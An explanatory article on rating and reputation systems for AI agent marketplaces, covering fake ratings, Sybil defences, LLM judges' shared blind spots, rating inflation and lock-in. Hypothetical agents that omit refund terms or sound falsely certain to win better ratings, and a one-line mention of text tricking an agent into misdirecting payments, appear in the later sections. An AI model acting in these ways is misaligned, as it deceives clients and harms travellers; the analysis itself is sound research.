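Limiting payments to shorter paths reduces the damage from bad ratings, but it also blocks honest payments. The Ethereum network had 1,055 agents and only 1,628 links. Of 100 test payments of about $12 or less, 44 were impossible along any combination of paths. With at most six links per path and four paths per payment, 41 went through, and with ten links and eight paths, 50 did. In artificial networks with far more links per agent, nearly all payments succeeded under the looser limits. Losing half its trade is a lot for a young market to give up for security, though the loss should shrink if agents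 build up more links.

The checks cost 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum when the client already has a direct link to the provider, and more for longer paths. That is negligible for a hotel booking but at least four times the median x402 payment of one cent.

AgentValve also depends on the TrustRoots, much as EigenTrust depends on its pre-trusted members. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between resisting Sybil attacks, doing without trusted parties and working in many settings. AgentValve gives up some independence from trusted parties, while Anduin relies on every client having chosen its existing providers well. Both also need a public record of who has paid or trusted whom. Competitors who know which wallet belongs to a travel company could use that record to see its suppliers' names and its spending.

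### Medians and limits per reviewer

A client can adopt some defences on its own, without a new protocol. The easiest is to replace the average rating with the median, the middle rating when all are sorted. The single entry of −800 that brought an average down to zero would barely move the median. Using the median is free, doesn't require disclosing information about anyone and excludes no one.

The median fails once an attacker has written more than half of the ratings. Eleven false ratings are enough to outnumber ten honest ones. They cost about 3 cents on Base, where most rated agents have fewer than ten ratings. The median also hides much of what clients want to know. If every rating is either good or bad, the median is "good" for A, B and C, but also for a provider that fails four jobs in ten. The median works better for measurements such as response times, where one absurd value can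 distort an average and clients mainly want a typical figure.

Counting only one rating per reviewer is just as easy. On Base, one wallet rated a single agent 1,181 times, and only one of those ratings would count. Honest regular customers would lose some influence, although they know the provider best. But an attacker can easily open more wallets. To raise B's average by a tenth of a star, it would need 67 wallets instead of one. If funding a wallet costs about as much as writing a rating, the attack on Base would cost 36 cents instead of 18.

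The two measures work best together because the median keeps one enormous number from distorting the result, while the limit stops a reviewer from entering ordinary numbers repeatedly. Neither makes extra identities harder to obtain.

### Ratings that require a payment

A client can also ignore ratings that don't come with proof of payment. Its software has to check each proof against the blockchain, because the ERC-8004 registry does not. This requirement would exclude nearly all of the feedback that Xiong and colleagues examined, including honest reports from programs that only test whether an agent responds. Providers of free services would have no usable ratings.

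This defence works much better against smears than against self-praise. To post a false rating of zero, an attacker would first have to buy something from its rival, and the rival would keep the money. Two such ratings were enough to do serious damage in the earlier example. They would cost the attacker 64 cents if the rival sells fare searches for 32 cents, but €1,800 if it sells €900 trips.

An attacker that buys from its own agent to give it good ratings is paying itself, so it loses only the fees. At a fee of 1.7 cents per payment, 67 fake purchases would add $1.14 to the cost of the false ratings, still a tiny fraction of the €540 a month that another tenth of a star might bring in.

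A marketplace can raise this cost by keeping a commission. At 6 percent, a fake €900 booking costs the attacker €54, and 67 of them cost €3,618. The marketplace must also weight ratings by the value of the job, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested, because otherwise the attacker could use 67 jobs at 32 cents each and pay about €1.29 in total commission. Honest traders pay the same commission, though they may get other services for it. A registry that anyone can use for a transaction fee collects no such commission.

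Proof of payment also reduces reviewers' privacy, because it links a rating to a particular purchase. A company that doesn't want to publish its purchases may stop rating its providers, and the registry would then lose some of its most experienced reviewers.

### Identities tied to legal owners

With all of these defences, identities are still easy to create. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. One remedy is for a trusted body to certify identities. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly proposes tying each AI agent's identity to a legal owner.

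If a registry counted one rating per owner, the attacker would need 67 people or companies to raise B's score. If it used shell companies that cost €100 each to set up, the attack would cost €6,700, about a year of the extra income at the lower estimate. But the same shells could rate many agents, so a business that sells false ratings could spread the cost over its customers.

Binding identities to owners would also help with problems other than false ratings. A client could see that nine competing booking agents belong to the same principal. In Kerr and Cohen's simulations, posing as several competitors in this way was the most profitable strategy against two of the three systems shown earlier. A principal could no longer escape a bad record by registering a new agent. A client that loses €900 would also know whom to sue, though a loss of 32 cents would not justify a lawsuit.

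Checking identity documents mainly makes it harder to join and reduces privacy. The fee for the check may keep out a student with one useful agent more effectively than it keeps out an organised fraudster. People whose documents the issuer doesn't accept can't join at all. The issuer also gains power over the market, which the designers of open registries wanted to avoid. Friedman and Resnick's certificate for a single pseudonym would protect privacy better and still allow the system to count one rating per owner, but a cheated client could sue only if somebody could reveal the name behind the pseudonym.

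A market could apply different rules to different agents. It could let providers register anonymously and require certificates only from reviewers, since only reviewers can submit false ratings. Or it could require certificates only from agents that handle large sums, where a one-time check costs little compared with the possible loss.

As Ramji and colleagues note, a credential proves who somebody is, not how well they work. Certificates also don't prevent collusion between real owners. Two principals can buy from each other for equal amounts and exchange perfect ratings, with valid identities and genuine proofs of payment. For a given client, Anduin would ignore their ratings unless they had also paid providers that the client uses, and AgentValve would still cap the money that honest clients have at risk with the pair.

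## What do honest ratings get wrong?

Even if a registry excluded every fake identity and every pair of colluding owners, its scores could still mislead. An honest client may not be able to tell good work from bad, or may keep quiet about bad work. The provider may also have changed since its clients rated it.

### Language models as judges

When software rates a job, a language model often judges whether an itinerary, a summary or a piece of code was good. Researchers test this by showing a model two answers and checking its choice against a trusted label. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly in about 92 percent of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test set, but in only 71 percent of 300 pairs from a set built for safety research. Five small open models scored about 65 percent on both sets.

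Random mistakes do limited damage. If clients misjudge 8 percent of successes and 8 percent of failures, a provider that succeeds 95 percent of the time gets 88 percent good ratings and one that succeeds 60 percent of the time gets 58 percent, so the better provider still ranks first.

Mistakes that all clients share are more harmful. Suppose booking agent E loses the reservation in 5 percent of its jobs, and the client always notices. Agent F never loses one, but in 20 percent of its jobs it doesn't mention that the fare is non-refundable. If every client runs a model that misses this omission, F gets 100 percent good ratings and E gets 95, and another thousand ratings won't change the order. If half the clients ran a model that caught the omission, F would fall to 90, below E.

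Clients that run the same model are likely to share such blind spots because every copy has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If F runs on that model too, the weakness that made it leave out the refund rule may also keep its clients from noticing the omission. Models from different companies can also share blind spots because the companies train and test them in similar ways.

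Hossain and colleagues measured how often judges err on the same pairs. They used the error correlation ρ, which is 0 if mistakes are independent and 1 if judges always err together. A group of n judges then carries about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten judges, made from the five small models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, which means that no number of judges with a correlation of 0.21 is worth more than about five.

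The formula applies to judges that examine the same piece of work, such as several evaluators deciding whether to release one payment. Clients of a booking agent usually see different jobs, so they make the same errors only if the provider keeps making the same kind of mistake, as F does.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture shared more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest models' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as those of Google's Gemini models were with each other (0.40). The correlation between strong models and small open ones was only 0.07, but a mixed panel of eleven was slightly less accurate by majority vote than GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

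Even a different type of judge can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two products called decision models. The maker of one decision model had warned that it might read negations and limits on scope too literally. Language models instructed to watch for these two problems still repeated nearly all of that decision model's confident errors.

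### A preference for familiar work

Language models may also favour work by models like themselves. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four. The judges saw the answers in both orders and made 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers.

A judge that often picks its own family's answers may do so because they are better, a problem that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also raises. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same answers. Answers from the Qwen family won 62.0 percent of their comparisons when a Qwen model judged them and 54.4 percent when the other judges did. All four families did better with a judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

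Familiarity may be the reason. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in an answer from their own family as in one from another family. A statistical adjustment for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 percent, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. These judges were also unreliable in general, and reversed more than half of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

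Other results vary a great deal:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.
- *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38 to +90 percent on one set of questions.
- In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every judge of combined text and images favoured itself to some degree.
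- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small family effects of +3.8, +2.6 and −2.8 points.

The models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. If most clients ran models from one family, providers built on that family might get slightly better ratings for the same work. The effect could be smaller or larger than in these tests, because a client usually rates one job at a time instead of comparing two.

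### Rising ratings

The evidence on how willing honest raters are to criticise comes from marketplaces where people rate each other. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and design. The share of freelancers who received five stars rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. Scores also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data.

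To check whether the work had improved, they looked for other signs of satisfaction. For ten months, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Private ratings fell over this period while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4 percent publicly gave four stars or more.

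The researchers also trained a program on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comment, then applied it to later reviews. Comments had become warmer, but this accounted for less than half of the rise in stars. The rest came from employers lowering their standards.

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise in average ratings by employers' reluctance to give low ones. Employers dislike harming freelancers, who may also complain to them. As the average rises, a four-star rating starts to harm a freelancer's prospects, so employers avoid giving it, and the average rises further.

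A change by the platform supports this explanation. It began publishing the private ratings as averages over batches of jobs, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had criticised them. The ratings started rising immediately, although the written comments hardly changed. At that rate, the average would have reached the maximum in about seven years. Anonymity did not stop the inflation, apparently because employers knew that a bad rating could still make it harder for a freelancer to find work.

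### Missing and retaliatory ratings

*Engineering cooperation*, by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, cites figures from Nosko and Tadelis showing that eBay traders had 99.3 percent positive feedback on average, and the median trader had 100 percent. But only about 70 percent of eBay traders left feedback, and those with a mildly bad experience were less likely to report it. Dellarocas and Wood studied the cases where feedback was missing and estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 percent of transactions.

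Nosko and Tadelis therefore divide a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, including those that buyers didn't rate. If two booking agents each have 99 good ratings and one bad one, both have 99 percent positive ratings. But if one did 110 jobs and the other did 200, the first got a good rating for 90 percent of its jobs and the second for 49.5 percent. Clients may have had harmless reasons for not rating the second agent, but the gap is a warning sign that doesn't show up in the usual percentage.

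One reason eBay users left no rating was fear of retaliation. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other openly. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated last and 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers who answered a negative rating with a negative one typically did so within 18 hours, but they typically took three days to respond to a positive one. Many sellers were evidently waiting for the buyer's rating and then giving the same kind in return.

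One of the two remedies Bolton and colleagues considered was blind feedback, in which the platform shows neither rating until both sides have rated or the deadline has passed, so neither side can base its rating on the other's. RentACoder, a market for programming jobs, switched to this system in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The average rating did not change significantly, but programmers received fewer ratings. At MercadoLivre in Brazil, which also used blind feedback, 18.7 percent of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4 percent on eBay in the United States. Differences in payment or postal services may explain some of that gap.

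The other remedy was to add a rating that only buyers could give. eBay did this and published only moving averages, so a seller could not tell which buyer had given a low rating. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used these ratings to study a change in 2008, when eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Sellers with poor ratings before the change tended to get better ones afterwards, though still lower than other sellers'.

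Ratings that are nearly all positive can still be useful, because rare complaints can carry a lot of information. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model of buyers' rating decisions to eBay data. In the model, the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type was above 95 percent after 25 transactions. For example, if good providers get a bad rating for 1 percent of jobs and poor ones for 10 percent, a good provider is about eleven times as likely as a poor one to have no bad ratings after 25 jobs.

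### Which of these problems would software share?

A principal can program its agent to rate every job against a fixed checklist. This would prevent most missing ratings and keep standards from drifting. But principals whose agents make tiny purchases may not think a rating is worth the transaction fee, which on Ethereum is several times the median x402 payment.

A language model that chooses the number freely might be lenient too, because it learned from reviews in which people gave five stars to anything acceptable. In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, most chat models described a refusal to help in neutral terms. The upward spiral is less likely if the software follows a checklist and isn't reluctant to harm anyone with a low rating. But an update to a popular model could change the standards of thousands of clients at once, making old and new ratings as hard to compare as the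 mixed scales in ERC-8004.

In ERC-8004, providers can't retaliate against an ordinary wallet by rating it, but they can see which wallet gave them a bad rating and refuse its next order or charge it more. A short program could do this to every critic automatically. Blind feedback wouldn't prevent it, because the critic's address eventually becomes public. Publishing only averages, as eBay did, would hide the critic, but clients could then no longer give less weight to ratings from suspicious wallets.

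### A different agent behind the same name

Even a perfectly accurate rating describes the provider only as it was when it was rated. The feedback stays with a registered agent after the agent is sold or its model, prompt or tools change. Even the principal may not know that the model has changed if its supplier updates it under the same name.

Suppose A and B each do ten jobs a week, and their principals switch them both to a cheaper model. From then on, six in ten of their jobs go well, down from nine in ten. Clients judge every job correctly and rate it immediately. The table shows the Beta scores.

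| Weeks after the change | A (10 old ratings) | B (200 old ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.869 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.847 |
| 8 | 0.630 | 0.812 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.798 |

A client that accepts any provider above 0.8 stops hiring A within a week but keeps hiring B until the tenth week. By then, B has failed 40 of its 100 new jobs, where the old model would have failed ten. Gatta and colleagues assume that clients give more business to a provider with a longer record, but here the long record delays the warning. A busier agent's score would fall sooner, but only after the same number of failures. With 1,000 jobs a day, B would fall below 0.8 in under three hours.

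If clients notice only half of the failures, they give good ratings to 80 percent of the new jobs. B's score then falls towards 0.8 but never below it.

Giving recent ratings more weight shortens the delay. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied does this by showing a score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score. A registry could also start a new record after each update, but principals might then put off repairs to protect their old ratings. Showing the current version's results beside the old score would avoid this. The registry would still have to find out about the update, and a principal that has switched to a cheaper model has little reason to announce it.

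### Easy jobs and hard jobs

A provider that hasn't changed can also disappoint a client who needs a different kind of work. Suppose most of B's 200 jobs were booking a single hotel room, and only ten were booking trips through several countries. Another agent, G, has done 100 jobs of each kind.

| Booking agent | Single rooms | Complex trips | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 177 of 190 good (93%) | 3 of 10 good (30%) | 180 of 200 good (90%) |
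| G | 97 of 100 good (97%) | 60 of 100 good (60%) | 157 of 200 good (78.5%) |

G is better at both kinds of job but has the lower overall score because it takes on more of the difficult ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A client that sees only the totals would choose B for a complex trip and have a 30 percent chance of success. Providers also learn that they can raise such a score by turning difficult jobs away.

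Separate scores for each type of task would correct this ranking. Filippas and colleagues cite a study by Kokkodis and Ipeirotis in which reputation scores predicted future performance better when they accounted for job category. But splitting the record leaves fewer ratings for each score, and B's score for complex trips would rest on ten jobs. Jobs within a category can also still differ in difficulty.

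An average can also leave out circumstances that matter to a particular client. In *Reputation Is a Living Record of Trust*, Carter describes how her AI agent rejected an events supplier she had used for years. The agent relied on an average rating and an old article about a troubled project, and had no information about how the supplier had rescued it. Carter runs a company that works on identity and trust for AI, so she has a commercial interest in alternatives to simple scores.

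### Refusal and candour

Ratings record what clients thought of a job, but the job may also affect other people. Suppose somebody asks a booking agent to reserve forty hotel rooms under false names, to resell during a festival. An agent that refuses protects the hotel and other travellers, who will never rate it. The person it turned away might give it a zero, which ERC-8004 allows even though no job took place. An agent that makes the reservations gets a good rating.

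Scores based on completed jobs or payments, such as SwarmScore and Anduin, don't drop when an agent refuses a job before payment. But an agent that accepts the job adds to its record, so the one that refuses falls behind.

Admitting uncertainty can lower a score too. Suppose two agents each quote 100 fares and get ten wrong. One marks 20 quotes as uncertain, including all ten wrong ones. Half of the clients who receive this warning are annoyed and give a bad rating, so 90 percent of the agent's ratings are good. The other agent sounds certain every time, and its clients discover three of the ten errors, so 97 percent of its ratings are good.

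The result depends on how clients behave. If only a fifth of the warnings lead to bad ratings, the candid agent gets 96 percent and scores higher than the other agent if clients discover more than four of that agent's ten errors. In this example, candour raises the score only if the share of errors that clients discover is more than twice the share of warnings that lead to bad ratings.

Reporting a problem can be risky for the same reason. If a booking agent tells the traveller that the travel agent has been adding a hidden margin, the travel agent still rates the booking agent. Principals who adjust their agents to get better ratings might therefore make them more compliant and more confident without intending any harm.

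This argument is plausible, but the agent-market experiments described so far did not test it. None compared the ratings of providers that refused a harmful request, admitted doubt or reported a problem with the ratings of providers that did not. The lower accuracy of strong models on safety comparisons is a reason for concern about software raters, but it does not show that they would give cautious providers lower ratings.

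Some clients may value caution. A company that is liable for its agents' bookings may prefer a provider that turns down suspicious orders, and it can tell its own agent to reward honest warnings. Ratings favoured honest sellers in the used-car market that Karten and colleagues simulated, but buyers there could see what they had bought, so the result may not hold for errors that clients never discover. An agent that refuses ordinary requests deserves its bad ratings, and a single score can't separate those refusals from justified ones. Relying on clients to value caution protects least against harmful requests, because the client who makes the request also rates the response.

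## Do ratings lock in established agents?

Clients can rate only the agents they hire, and they mostly hire agents that already have good ratings. Booking agent B gets jobs because of its 200 ratings, and every job can bring another rating. Agent D has no ratings, so clients pass it over, and a month later it still has none, however good it is. This can happen even if every client is honest and judges every job correctly.

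### One unlucky job

Suppose two new booking agents, H and K, each do 90 percent of their jobs well. A client gives each of them one trial job and afterwards always hires the one with the higher average. The chance that exactly one of them fails its trial is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

The agent that failed then has an average of zero. The other has one good rating, so its average always stays above zero, and the client never hires the unlucky agent again. The Beta rule hardly helps. It scores the two agents 0.33 and 0.67, and if the leader then failed every job, the client would switch only after the fourth failure.

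An overrated agent gets more jobs, and its failures bring its score down, but an underrated agent gets no jobs, so nothing corrects its score. If H succeeds 95 percent of the time and K succeeds 80 percent of the time, there is a 4 percent chance that H fails its trial and K passes. The client would then have about 15 more failures per hundred jobs with K than it would with H, and it would never discover the mistake from its own records.

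Sharing ratings can spread one agent's bad luck across the market. If a hundred travel agents each tested two equally good providers privately, about nine would drop the first because of an unlucky trial and about nine would drop the second, so both providers would stay in business. If all hundred relied on the same pair of public trials, they would do much less testing, but there would be an 18 percent chance that they all dropped the same provider.

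Some designs strengthen the loop. AgentRank-UC bases an agent's score partly on how often clients hire it. Krishanamachari and Rajesh also suggest giving slightly more visibility to agents that reliably report on their dealings. They call the result a virtuous cycle, in which visible agents attract more work and the extra data from that work raises their rank further. An agent without work does not benefit, although it starts with a rank above zero.

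### Does early luck last?

The best evidence on lock-in comes from people. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest into eight "worlds", and these participants also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

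Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more from one world to another than between random halves of the group without counts. In a second experiment, the researchers sorted the list by popularity, and success became still more unequal and harder to predict. Sorting moved popular songs to the top and also made their popularity more obvious, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. AI shopping agents respond strongly to position, which suggests that a registry sorted by score could strengthen the loop.

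Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the group without counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the popularity figures so that unpopular songs looked popular. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs.

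A market for booking agents could be more prone to lock-in because a client can't sample a booking before paying for it, and so depends more on what others have done than participants who could listen to a song before downloading it. It could also be less prone, because an agent's score drops when the agent fails, while a song's download count never falls.

Hiring is closer to the case of AI agents. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, ran an experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. She advertised data-entry jobs of about ten hours, and 3,767 workers applied at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and rated their performance from one to five. Half of those hired were eligible for a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four. The others could receive only a bland sentence like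 those most employers leave. The table shows the workers' outcomes over the following two months, excluding the experimental jobs.

| Later outcome | Not hired by Pallais | Hired, ordinary review | Hired, eligible for detailed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New workers who found a job | 12% | 30% | no clear further gain |
| New workers' average earnings | $10 | $27 | no clear further gain |
| Experienced workers who found a job | 55% | 53% | 69% |
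| Experienced workers' average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

One short job and an ordinary review more than doubled a new worker's chance of finding more work. The effect of doing the job is probably larger, because the figures include the 18 percent of hired workers who did no work. One more ordinary review had no measurable benefit for experienced workers.

The public ratings, rather than the hiring itself, seem to have helped the hired workers find new jobs. Other employers could see at once that Pallais had hired a worker, but couldn't see the rating until nine to eleven days later. The hired workers were no more likely than the others to find new jobs before the ratings appeared, but became more likely to find them in the week after.

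The advantage also lasted. For new and experienced workers together, being hired raised average earnings by about $20 over two months and $66 over six. That is roughly $10 a month at first and $11 a month later, so the monthly benefit of a randomly assigned first job grew only slightly.

### Concentration of demand and of ownership

Payment records give a partial picture of concentration among AI agents. Of the roughly 50,000 providers in the x402 data that Ramji and colleagues collected, only 3,649 had two or more clients in a 90-day window. This doesn't prove lock-in, because many of the others may be tests or abandoned projects.

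Spending is also concentrated among clients. Of the 813 clients in their accuracy test, the top tenth accounted for 91 percent of the money. This figure doesn't measure how payments are distributed among providers, but if those 79 clients all chose providers by the same rule, that rule would direct most of the group's spending.

To measure lock-in among providers, researchers would need each provider's share of jobs over time and a record of how often newcomers overtake established ones. They would also need a comparison market without ratings, because business can become concentrated there too, as it did in Erlei and Meub's simulated market.

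Concentration of demand also differs from concentration of ownership. Suppose ten booking agents each get a tenth of the jobs, but one principal owns nine of them. Demand looks evenly spread, but one owner gets 90 percent of the business. In a second market, B might win nearly every job while ten different principals own the ten agents. Giving newcomers more trial jobs would help there, but in the first market it might give nine tenths of those jobs to the dominant owner.

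Registration data can't show who owns which agents. For example, the thousands of addresses that received agents from the Nookplot account could belong to thousands of people or to very few.

### The cost of giving newcomers a chance

A client can reserve some of its jobs, say one in ten, for agents with little or no record. If H succeeds 95 percent of the time but failed its trial, five successful jobs would raise its average to 83 percent, above K's long-run average of 80 percent. If all the reserved jobs went to H, this would take about fifty jobs in total.

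But the neglected agent may really be worse. If the client already hires H, reserving a tenth of its jobs for K leads to about 1.5 extra failures per hundred jobs. The client can reduce K's share as evidence accumulates, but as long as new agents keep arriving, clients have to keep running trials and risking extra failures.

Fake newcomers can also use up the reserved jobs. If a market has 10,000 bookings a month and 1,000 untried agents, reserving a tenth of the bookings for them gives each agent one job a month. If one principal then registers 9,000 copies of its software, the copies will get nine tenths of the reserved jobs.

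Instead of reserving jobs, a client can rank agents by optimistic estimates, using the bonus for uncertainty mentioned earlier. A standard version is

average + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of jobs the agent has done and N is the total for all agents. The bonus shrinks as an agent does more work and slowly grows while it is idle. If one of the two new agents failed its trial and the other has done five jobs well, the first scores 1.89 and the second 1.85, so the unlucky agent gets another chance. An untried agent gets a job before either of them.

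Both methods weaken the deterrent against whitewashing, because a cheat that returns under a new name gets the same trial jobs as an honest beginner. Limiting trials to 32-cent fare searches reduces how much a cheat can steal, but success at such searches is weak evidence that an agent can handle a €900 trip.

Pallais explains that employers also try too few new workers, because the employer bears the cost of a trial while much of the benefit of a public review goes to the worker. In her experiment, each hire cost $16.64 on average, and 30 percent of the workers who returned their data got more than a third of the entries wrong. She still estimates that the experiment's benefits to the market exceeded its costs, under assumptions she considers plausible. Total employment rose in the job categories she had hired from most heavily, so her workers did not simply take jobs from others.

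The workers in her study could not pay employers to try them, but the principal of an AI agent can offer the agent's first jobs free or even pay clients to accept them. The principal of a bad agent can do the same. In the *Harvesting Ratings* model, customers rate value for money, so a low-quality newcomer can collect good ratings by charging little. Customers then learn less about quality from the ratings, which discourages good newcomers from entering. Making it easier to leave a rating has a similar effect in the model, and software can rate a job with almost no effort.

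Clients can reduce this problem by rating the work itself, regardless of its price. A marketplace could also use its commission to fund trials of randomly chosen newcomers. Its established providers would then pay part of the cost of finding their competitors.

### Hiding ratings on purpose

A marketplace can help newcomers by restricting what it publishes about established providers. *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) studies when this benefits customers. In its model, firms pay to enter a market without knowing whether they are good or bad. Prices are fixed, and each firm can serve only a limited number of customers. A firm's rating is the probability that it is good, given its reviews so far.

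If the marketplace publishes everything, customers visit only the firms above a certain rating. A newcomer has to reach that level through the few customers who ignore ratings. Firms with low ratings want more reviews, because they have little to lose and may rise. Top firms want fewer, because they are already selling as much as they can. Popular firms get most of the reviews, which is the opposite of what both groups want.

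The best policy of the kind Vellodi considers is to collect every review until a firm reaches a set rating and then stop. The firm keeps that rating and sells at full capacity as long as it stays in business. This prospect attracts more firms, so more customers can get service. But if the threshold is 0.9, 10% of the firms that reach it are bad, and customers never find out which ones.

This result applies poorly to AI agents. In Vellodi's model, customers benefit from having more firms because each firm has limited capacity, whereas a principal can run many copies of an agent. Even in the model, publishing everything is best if prices can adjust. Vellodi also assumes that a firm's quality never changes, but a provider whose reviews have stopped could switch to a cheaper language model without affecting its rating.

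Letting old ratings expire is less drastic. If they lapse after 90 days, the agent that failed its only trial becomes unrated again, and a client that tests newcomers may give it another job. But a cheat's bad ratings expire too, and clients lose accurate information about established agents whose quality has not changed.

### When the leader really is better

Concentration may also reflect real quality. If B is the best booking agent and its principal can run enough copies, clients do best if they all hire it. Economists call it a superstar effect when small differences in quality lead to large differences in success. AI shopping agents react so strongly to a difference of a tenth of a star that they could produce this effect even if every rating were accurate.

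Market shares and scores alone can't show whether an agent succeeded through quality or luck, because either could make it popular and give it a good score. A marketplace could test this by assigning some jobs at random and having judges assess the results without knowing which agent did the work. Distinguishing a 90 percent success rate from 85 percent with reasonable confidence takes nearly 700 jobs per agent. For two agents that charge 32 cents a job, this would cost about $440. For €900 trips, only a marketplace with many real bookings could collect enough data.

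A marketplace could also copy the design of the music experiment by listing the same new agents in several registries and showing clients only the ratings from their own registry. If B comes to lead in every registry, the likely explanation is quality, but if a different agent leads in each, the leads are probably due to luck.

The timing of such tests matters because an early lead can make an agent better. B's principal can spend its extra income on a stronger language model or more computing power. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a similar loop could operate across the whole economy, with richer people buying more capable agents that earn them still more money. They cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, but the loop itself is a prediction.

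If B won its first jobs by luck and used the income to improve, a test today would correctly show that B is better than D. A client that needs a booking today can rely on that result. But the test would not show whether D would have done as well with the same start. To learn that, researchers would have to assign the first jobs at random, as Pallais did, and follow the agents from the beginning.

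Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent an equal budget of virtual money to bid for shared resources such as computing power. They acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid more effectively. An equal budget would help D build a record only if D could spend it on trials.

### Who keeps the record?

A marketplace that keeps the scores has power over the agents it rates. If B can't take its 200 ratings elsewhere, it has to start as a newcomer on any other marketplace. With the earlier figures (an income of 10 per period, five periods without income and a discount factor of 0.9), moving would cost B about 41. Its current marketplace could therefore charge it up to 4.1 more per period than a rival before moving became worthwhile.

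Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents unable to communicate across platforms would end up in "walled gardens", and they recommend open standards. They also describe how an agent could carry its record with it. A marketplace would sign a digital credential confirming, for example, that the agent completed a transaction. The agent would store the credential and show it to a new client, who could check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace that issued it.

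However, agents choose which credentials to show, so B could present the 180 for its good jobs and leave out the 20 for its bad ones. The marketplace could sign B's totals instead, but B could still omit its entire record at a marketplace where it had done badly. A public registry such as ERC-8004 prevents this because clients can read everything recorded under the agent's identity.

But a record that follows an agent everywhere can also spread an unfair rating. Suppose agent A earns equal amounts on four marketplaces, and a client's false complaint drives away the customers who see it. If each marketplace keeps its own ratings, A loses a quarter of its income. If all four share one record, A can lose all of it. The shared record also stops a cheat from escaping a bad rating by changing marketplaces.

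An appeals body could in principle remove unfair ratings, but it would need power over the record, and the designers of open registries wanted nobody to have that power. oDesk let workers remove a rating if they refunded their pay. The refund compensated the employer, and a wrongly criticised worker could get rid of the rating, but only by working for free. A bad worker could also use the refund to hide a failure from the next employer.

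### When the top-rated agent fails

Suppose each of the four booking agents breaks down on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, and a thousand clients need bookings every day. If all the clients use B, all thousand lose service on one day in a hundred. If they split evenly among the four agents, at least 250 lose service on about four days in a hundred, but all thousand lose it on the same day only about once in a hundred million days.

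On average, ten clients a day lose service in both cases. But when everyone depends on B, a thousand travel agents have to find a replacement at the same time, perhaps from providers that have never handled so much work. B's score doesn't reflect this danger, because each client rates only its own job. A client that hires the top-rated agent may be choosing sensibly for itself while adding to a risk that all clients share.

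B's clients can share failures other than breakdowns. A faulty update could put the same error into every booking B makes, or an attacker could find a text that tricks B into sending payments to the wrong account and use it against all of B's clients. Spreading the work among four agents gives little protection against these failures if all four run on the same language model.

Ratings could also make many clients switch providers at the same time. If a thousand travel agents refuse any provider that scores below 0.8, they will all leave B when its score falls below that threshold. Their sudden demand could overload A, whose score would then fall too. Tomašev and colleagues compare agent markets with high-speed share trading, where interactions between automated traders are thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010. They recommend automatic controls that can freeze a malfunctioning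 agent before the damage spreads. But if nearly everyone uses B, freezing it would stop most bookings.

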